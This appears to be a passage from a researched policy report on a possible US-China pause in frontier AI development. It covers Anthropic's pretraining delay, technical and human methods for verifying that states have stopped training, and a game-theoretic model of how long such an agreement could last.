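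Anthropic answers this too, by listing the adoption of AI at home and its distribution abroad as separate parts of the competition. It thinks China could win both with slightly weaker models. China's strategy could also change, because its emphasis on adoption suits a country that is short of chips and can't easily take the lead, and an American pause would give it an opportunity to do so that it lacks now. Some Chinese companies are clearly aiming at the frontier already. Still, if Beijing isn't trying to reach the frontier first, it is less likely to rush to overtake the United States during a pause, which makes a short pause less dangerous.

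Talk of a race may also help to cause one. In international relations, this is called the *security dilemma*. A country arms itself for defence, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the current competition partly to a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times interpreted even the calls to slow down as an attempt to contain China. The newspaper has an interest in promoting that view, but it is an easy one to reach when plans combine a slower pace at home with tighter controls on Chinese chips.

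Anthropic replies that Beijing was competing long before anybody restricted its access to chips. The Made in China 2025 programme and China's main semiconductor fund both began years before the export controls. American hostility therefore didn't start the competition, but it could still affect how intense the competition becomes. Any such effect matters most for a coordinated pause, which needs Beijing's cooperation.

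### What happened when Anthropic slowed down?

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is a small real-world test of what a company loses by slowing down alone. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. It had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. If safety work hasn't advanced enough by January, the company will wait longer.

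The delay amounts to less than a six-week pause because Anthropic is still doing smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, and customers can still use every existing model. The separate 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research is much shorter than the 60 days or more that Amodei recommends a law require. He evidently thinks a company acting alone can hold back less than it could if its rivals had to do the same.

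Even so, six weeks of work may produce more progress than it did a year earlier. The evaluation group METR, which ABC News cites, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, six weeks of work in 2026 would produce about as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, since many things move a newly listed share, but it doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down for safety.

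Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too, and Gangwar asked whether any would. Three days after the announcement, Rojas wrote that OpenAI and Google were keeping up frequent updates, and mentioned no matching delay. This fits the claim that rivals carry on when one company slows. But three days is too short for a lab to change its training plans, and a competitor might delay without announcing it.

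Altman was quicker to promise embedded evaluators in September, but accepting them is much easier for a company than delaying a frontier model. If other labs continue to copy only the easier measures, the "race to the top" will make them more open to inspection without slowing any of them down, and a company that wants a longer pause will have to wait for a law.

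## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

American officials could visit American labs to check that they were obeying a law to slow down. A treaty with China would have to work between governments that spy on each other and keep secret much of what the other would need to inspect.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a method from nuclear inspections. Each country declares who owns its large groups of AI chips and what those chips have been doing, and inspectors then test whether the declaration is true and complete. A government that wanted to cheat could do so in four ways:

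- Run a forbidden training job in a declared data centre and describe it as something else.
- Declare the job honestly and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules.
- Run the job in a declared data centre and leave it out of the declaration.
- Run the job in a data centre that nobody declared.

A sensible cheat chooses the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors caught 99% of false descriptions but only 10% of hidden data centres, cheats would hide data centres, and inspectors would catch about 10% of cheats.

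A total shutdown would be fairly easy to check, because chips that draw no power are doing no work. But during a pause, companies would keep running existing models to answer users, which is called *inference*. The same chips can usually do both inference and training, so inspectors would have to tell which kind of work the chips were doing.

### How have researchers studied this?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed earlier research, talked to experts, and estimated how long each method of checking would take to develop. They assume that governments strongly want the agreement to work, but that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on secret AI and billions more on defeating the inspectors. They want checks that make a violation far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take 100 times as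 long.

Baker's team listed more than 20 methods, looked for ways to defeat each one, and asked 18 experts in fields such as computer security and chip design to point out mistakes. They grouped the best methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three layers use technology: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The researchers found a plausible answer to every trick they identified, which is encouraging, but many of those answers are still only proposals.

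The six layers are also meant for big projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. At the speed the 2025 draft treaty assumes, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in two months. That is ten times the draft's highest limit, so a smaller project could violate that treaty and go undetected even if all six layers worked as intended.

### Tracking chips from the factory

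Chips are easiest to track when they are new. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and that no company matches TSMC at packaging the memory and processor together. Inspectors could record every new chip at the factory, then visit data centres and check that a random sample had arrived. A missing chip would show that somebody had diverted it.

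A cheater could steal chips in transit, though Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory that makes frontier chips. No international register of chips exists yet, but Scher and Thiergart think governments could create one in under a year.

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. But if governments tracked all new chips, inspectors would only have to search for the missing old ones.

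Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing its reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. A cheat who extracted that key could have another device answer from the expected place. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from the most capable states.

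### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all those that used less.

Cooling is the main clue to a large data centre. A building for 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

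Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency sites. Inspectors would also need the local power company to share its records. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible to hide, so inspectors couldn't rule one out with full confidence.

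A state that wanted to cheat might split its chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine one spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres, each using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but a determined state could still afford it if costs rose by 30%. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings.

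### What could inspectors see on site?

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moved them between visits. If they had seen the building's plans and watched its construction, they could also look for hidden rooms. None of this requires new technology, and nuclear treaties provide precedents for most of it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares secretly training a model under such inspection to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works for declared data centres, but not for hidden ones that inspectors don't know about.

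Inspectors would need the right to enter suspicious undeclared sites at short notice. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request such inspections, which the inspected country may not refuse, but no state has ever requested one. Countries could also make inspection harder by moving AI chips to military bases.

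Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so one option is to limit how chips communicate. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to it. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. Engineers could divide a data centre into small groups, or *pods*, of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The pods could still answer users' questions, since a page of text takes up only a few thousand bytes, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

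Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need to verify an agreement soon. Limiting connection speeds would restrict some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and new training methods might work over slower connections. The pods would also have to be small, because at the draft treaty's assumed speed, one pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations by itself in about three months.

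### Can devices record what the chips are doing?

The most direct approach is to have the chips keep records. *Secure boot* makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job. A related feature, *confidential computing*, lets people run an agreed program on data they can't read. Several chip companies sell or plan versions of these features, though not for treaty inspections.

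Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chip protections would withstand a hostile government. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken them, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips that companies in the other country had designed.

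Separate devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because they can be simple enough for both governments to take apart and examine. *Network taps* copy some of the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, but so far only as a schematic design. Taps on every connection would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips, while taps farther from the chips would miss part of the traffic.

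Another proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. Engineers would seal an AI chip and a small security processor in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's work or control which other chips it connects to. Technicians could add some versions to existing chips, but they would have to find the chips first.

Sensors are simpler and reveal less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the electric current that Nvidia's H200 chips draw during training, inference and other work, including training hidden inside a declared inference service. Hidden training is the right case to study, because a cheat would try to make training look like inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might accept 20% slower training to disguise it. They think sensors would work better if an inspector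 could briefly see the code, record the power use of an approved job, and later compare the chips' behaviour with that record.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can also repeat some of a developer's training. The developer saves the data, the code and copies of the model at regular intervals while training it. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals on computers that both governments trust, and check whether they get roughly the same result.

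They don't need to repeat much. If 5% of the recorded intervals are false and inspectors repeat 50, the chance of choosing at least one false interval is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A developer might still invent data that gives the expected answer for work it never did, and researchers have no complete defence against this yet. Governments also lack a data centre that both sides trust for the tests. Scher and Thiergart think building one might take years of joint work.

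Re-running can't reveal work that nobody declared, so inspectors would also have to account for all the time the chips were available. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are left unexplained. At the draft treaty's assumed speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the treaty's highest limit. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors and other outside measurements will always be somewhat imprecise, so these methods suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

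### Would somebody talk?

A secret AI project would need many people, any of whom might report the violation, reveal it by mistake in an interview, or tell a foreign spy. OpenAI credited 287 of its contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, not counting many who built or maintained the data centres.

Governments could begin using whistleblowers and interviews almost immediately. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

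A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, and they act independently, the chance that somebody exposes it that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A careful government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell as few as possible. AI makes it easier to tell few people, because a project that uses AI for research needs fewer human researchers.

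National intelligence agencies can check for violations of a pause without the other country's cooperation, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages, and looking for suspicious purchases of chips. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. A country with good counter-intelligence can still hide violations, and an agency may be unwilling to show other governments its evidence if that would expose its source.

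### Could anyone check a ban on research?

Scher examines how to check compliance with restrictions on research like those in the 2025 draft treaty, which he helped write. He lists 28 methods and ranks them by his own judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He considers three groups that might cheat: secret government projects, known AI companies and small groups of independent researchers.

He cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty allows people to keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so researchers could have done much of this work on chips that inspectors wouldn't know about.

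But methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Scher proposes that inspectors, or AI programs working for them, review the code for training runs in declared data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a secret project from using those data centres, but not from using a large data centre of its own.

For known AI companies, Scher likes automated reviews of code and of the questions people ask AI models. He also discusses resident auditors, similar to the evaluators now working inside Anthropic. For secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law.

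Scher thinks hidden data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research. Until then, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, whom governments can track. Afterwards, it may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher works for an institute that wants AI development stopped, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard a ban would be to check.

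### How much would each country have to reveal?

Inspectors need information, but a rival could use the same information to copy an AI model, attack a data centre or learn military secrets. This problem has limited treaties before. War on the Rocks describes how negotiators failed to agree a complete ban on nuclear testing and instead signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive inspections.

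Some information is less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so they might have accepted sharing a list of data centres too. Counting chips and checking cables reveal little about how a model works. Code and *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much more valuable. Scher and Thiergart expect that some governments may eventually guard them as closely as they guard the locations of nuclear weapons.

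The usual solution, called *structured transparency*, is to let inspectors learn the answer to a question without seeing the evidence behind it. For example, they might learn that a training run stayed below the limit, but nothing about the code. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* promotes this approach. Amodo works on such tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

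Lawfare considers confidential computing good enough to start with, and cites a trial by Anthropic, the British government's AI safety institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. The trial shows that outsiders can test a model without taking it away. But its participants were cooperating, and none had a hostile state's resources or motives. Trusting a mathematical proof also requires trusting the machine that produces it.

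For rival countries, Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre under shared control. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so they could trust the results. The inspected country would control everything that left the building, so it could make sure the inspectors took away little more than a yes or no answer.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores what both countries might accept. Its twelve authors include researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. They recommend turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want the two countries to develop the technology in ways that both can trust, since each would otherwise suspect the other of building in a secret weakness.

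Their collaboration shows that Chinese and Western experts can discuss verification in some detail, but not that either government would let the other's inspectors in. The experts write that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will require more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

### How might someone find 10,000 hidden chips?

A country could join a pause but keep 10,000 H100s, bought before the treaty, in an undeclared data centre. These would be about 1% of the roughly one million chips that might be missing worldwide. Together they would perform about 10^19 useful operations per second at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

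How long they need depends on what counts as dangerous:

| Training run | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the highest limit in the 2025 draft | 28 hours |
| 10^25 operations, the limit in another proposal | 12 days |
| 10^26 operations | 4 months |
| 10^27 operations, the limit in two further proposals | 3 years and 2 months |

Better methods would shorten the longest run. If they cut the computing power needed by two-thirds in a year, the country could spend that year on research and then train an equally good model in about 13 months, finishing after 25 months instead of 38.

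Factory tracking wouldn't find these chips, because they left the factory too early to be tracked. Re-running declared work wouldn't find them either, nor would devices fitted only in declared data centres. Satellites would probably spot a stand-alone data centre with cooling towers on its roof or beside it, but they might miss one inside a large factory. The power company would see a steady 10-megawatt load, but that could have an innocent explanation. Whistleblowers and spies would have a better chance, because people would have to install and maintain the chips and train the model. Any of these clues might justify a surprise inspection.

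Suppose, for illustration only, that in any month whistleblowers have a 10% chance of exposing the project, intelligence agencies also have a 10% chance, and satellites and power records together have a 5% chance. If the three work independently, the chance that the project goes undetected is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77% a month. Over a four-month run, that chance falls to 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of discovery.

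The country could split the chips among ten sites of 1,000 to avoid detection by satellite. If that made training 30% slower, the run would take about five months, and whistleblowers and spies would still have about a 65% chance of finding it. More sites would probably also need more staff, which would raise the chance of someone talking. But a small, loyal team could make both whistleblowing and spying fail, so the two methods' chances of success aren't really independent.

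Over 28 hours, the same figures give about a 1% chance of discovery, so a hidden cluster would probably pass the draft treaty's deliberately low limit before anyone caught it. Inspectors would have much longer to find a project that needs 10^26 or 10^27 operations. Whether a 65% chance of discovery would deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and what happens if it is caught.

### What is ready, and what may never be?

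If governments agreed to a pause tomorrow, they could register large data centres, count the chips inside, switch some off and watch the rest with cameras. They could also interview staff, reward whistleblowers and use their existing satellites and spies. With a little more engineering, they could divide data centres into pods. These methods would give reasonable evidence about large, declared sites but would work less well against a state that had hidden chips in advance.

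*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about technology. It classes inspections, power monitoring and the analysis of trade data as ready to use. Meters inside chips, methods of proving how a developer trained a model, and remote off switches all still need research, though they are what a treaty most needs. Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how long several methods would take:

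| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them in data centres | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitoring what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Sealing chips so that tampering leaves traces | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | 2–4 years |
| Adding a FlexHEG beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 year to make and install |
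| Building FlexHEG features into new chips | 3–5 years |
| Making chips that can run models but not usefully train them | At least 2 years, then time for mass production |

These estimates date from November 2024, but they count from when somebody funds the work, so the two-year methods aren't necessarily ready now. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected a further $2–10 million for related hardware the next year, which is very little for technology that has to withstand a government spending billions. They don't estimate dates for their six layers. They say that methods based on people could start with little preparation, but that a cheat could probably get round the technical ones until engineers make much more progress.

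The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that inspectors could check some agreements with existing hardware, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It suggests that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years. More money would probably speed this up.

Small projects may never be checkable. Nobody has a reliable way to find every group of eight chips, every copy of a stolen model or every researcher with a new idea. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better methods could find much smaller data centres than satellites can today. Baker and colleagues think governments probably can't permanently prevent people from building AI of a given ability, and should use the time verification gives them to prepare defences.

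How much time that is depends largely on research. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed by two-thirds a year, a project that requires 100,000 H100s today will require about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Satellites can probably still find a project that uses 10,000, but probably not one that uses 1,000.

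## How long could an agreement hold?

Verification gives each side time to react to cheating, and a pause holds only while that time is long enough. Inspectors only have to catch cheats often enough, and early enough, that cheating isn't worth trying. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause, one of which may secretly restart. With his starting numbers, a voluntary pause in the model can last about 19 months.

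He calls those numbers illustrative and says he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing why a pause might weaken even if both countries keep to it, and what would make it last longer.

### Why would both countries race if both prefer a pause?

Gan assumes that the countries face a *prisoners' dilemma*. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. The table gives Gan's payoffs to one country, where higher is better.

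| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by secretly advancing (a *breakout*) and 2.5 by pausing too. If its rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so without an agreement both countries advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing.

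To reach these payoffs, Gan values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at a further 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2.

- Cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
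- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

### How long does a leader stay ahead after it stops?

In Gan's model, a country with a six-month lead can pause for 12 months, rather than six, before losing it, because a follower that copies the leader slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls *diffusion*, and this closes a share δ (delta) of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G and the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at a rate of:

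a + δG

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research when the leader stops.

While the leader was still moving, the follower kept pace at a speed of a + δG₀. The *raw lead* is the time it would take to cover the gap at that speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives:

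T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is close to 1 if the follower copies almost nothing, and rises as the follower copies more. It reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, which means the follower gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion. At that ratio, a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that America is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. Gan didn't measure how much the follower copies, but calculated it from those two estimates. In his full model, where AI also speeds up research while the follower catches up, the figure is 81%. The formula shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but the one-year estimate is still the AI Futures Project's judgement.

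### What could the leader achieve alone?

Gan's model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. He again uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a second country is also racing, the chance is 80%.

If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If it spends those months just serving customers, the risk falls only to 71%, and the follower overtakes the leader. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research rather than the delay.

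A leader can also slow down without stopping. It can stay ahead indefinitely by moving at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's example takes less than 1% of its compute. But going that slowly leaves it almost no lead for responding to a surprise, and the risk is still about 70%. Spending 5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety brings the risk down to 41%.

Gan finds that some rules that make the leader safer increase the global risk. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Making the leader's researchers use older models, a stronger version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the follower, which does less safety research, can catch up at the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because extra time is worth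 more when smarter AIs can help with safety. Gan's result is a good reason to be wary of slowing down late while a rival is still racing.

The leader could instead try to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, lengthens it to only 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost, so these figures don't show that security is the better investment.

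### How much monitoring would deter a cheat?

A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, the two are in a race and it gets 1.0. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay as long as:

chance of escape × 3.2 + chance of being caught × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This holds if the chance of escape is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%, so inspectors only need at least a 32% chance of catching the cheat within the *response window*, the time the cheat's rival has to discover the breakout and act.

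Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breakout. The chance that it escapes for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw), so the least monitoring that deters is:

m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate, m, has to be at least 0.032. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk for a government with these payoffs, even though inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

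Countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The smallest m that deters cheating equals this limit when the window is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

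The threat to restart also has to be believable. The threat is believable with these payoffs, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

A cautious government may still want better odds, since a country that tried to cheat would succeed about two times in three. Even a 50% chance of catching it within 12 months requires an m of 0.058, slightly more than either country in the example will accept. Gan's agreement therefore depends on each government trusting that the other has weighed the advantages and disadvantages as he describes.

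### Why does the response window shrink?

During Gan's pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months. He assumes that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that breaks out later starts from the same models but has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up with the leader.

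| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Does cooperation beat racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. The gap between their models is still the same as on the first day, so an outside observer comparing the models would see no change.

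If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start, because neither country will pay for an m above 0.028 and deterrence needs 0.032 from the beginning. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

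The countries can make the agreement last longer by doing safety research together. If the follower agrees to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors can check that it does, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and lasts until month 25.5 with the original monitoring cost.

### How much safer would a mutual pause make the world?

Gan's estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on the *closure rule*, his assumption about what happens after one country finishes the dangerous period. His main rule is that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. He also tries a rule in which the other country carries on until it finishes too.

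| | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | — |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | — |

Over 12 months, a mutual pause is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone. But a mutual pause can continue, whereas the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without losing its lead. If both countries carry on to the end, even a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, mainly because the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate. That is a strong reason to require the follower to do more safety work, or to settle in advance what each country may do after the pause.

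These figures also assume that nobody cheats. In Gan's game, a pause can hold for under 19 months at the original monitoring cost, so the countries couldn't count on the 7% or 2.3% without cheaper monitoring or some other improvement.

The game also assumes that governments see a 40% risk from racing, rather than the 80% used in the table. If they believed the higher figure, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart after discovering a breakout, so its threat to do so would deter nobody. The agreement would then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research has made a race less deadly. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% risk, about the same as Amodei's estimate for things going very badly, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately. People who disagree about the danger of AI can therefore also disagree about whether a pause would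 hold.

### What if Gan's other assumptions are wrong?

Gan's result depends most on the payoffs, which make control over AI worth four times as much as survival without it. If survival were worth 4 and control 1, the same formulas would give 3.85 for cooperation, 3.2 for a breakout, 3.0 for waiting and 1.9 for a race. Each country would then do best by pausing, whatever its rival did. Gan's values aren't absurd, since control might mean safety from foreign domination as well as prestige or profit, but other reasonable values would remove the incentive to break a pause.

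A breakout may also gain less than he assumes. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it, perhaps to attack the leader or force concessions.

Cooperation ends sooner if the follower relies less on copying. If diffusion provides 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, cooperation ends after eight months, and at 41% it ends after two and a half. Anyone who expects Chinese labs to continue easily without American models to copy should therefore also expect a mutual pause to be harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost.

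Uneven bargaining positions also shorten the agreement. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. Gan also assumes that a secret breakout by the leader always takes 12 months. If the breakout gets faster as the leader's compute grows, the agreement's limit falls to month 12.4.

He assumes only two countries, each acting as one decision-maker. Real governments have to control several companies, and a third country could keep building while the other two pause. The United States and China might still restrain a third country that is far behind, but they would have to watch it as well as each other, which would reduce what they gain from the pause.

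In Gan's model, governments decide once and can't punish a cheat later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies countries that decide repeatedly. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and race permanently if the other cheats. This works if the countries benefit enough from continuing to cooperate and a decisive breakthrough is unlikely in any one round. It therefore works least well when a breakthrough is close, which is also when a pause is most urgent.

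### Would a cap on chips help?

The response window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows. If a treaty held that capacity constant, a country that broke out in month 24 would be no faster than one that broke out on the first day. Gan doesn't model this case, but it follows from his equations. He does model faster growth, and when compute doubles every three months, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

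Controls on new chips could therefore determine how long a treaty lasts, as well as help find hidden data centres. Gan's result is a good argument for the chip controls in the 2025 draft treaty and in Plan A, which needs its pause to last five years. But a strict cap would leave companies with fewer chips for their customers, making cooperation more expensive.

Capping chips also limits the compute overhang, the unused compute available when a pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" and suggests "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it.

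Governments could also choose how much warning they want and set the other limits accordingly. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It recommends keeping every developer two to three years from dangerous AI, so that governments would probably still have one year even if that estimate were badly wrong. Regulators could lengthen that time by allowing fewer chips or destroying the most capable models.

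The Iran deal collapsed for political reasons, so a good technical margin isn't enough to make an agreement last. AI progress is also harder to predict than uranium enrichment, because a better AI model can speed up work on the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the rest.

### What if each side prefers restraint?

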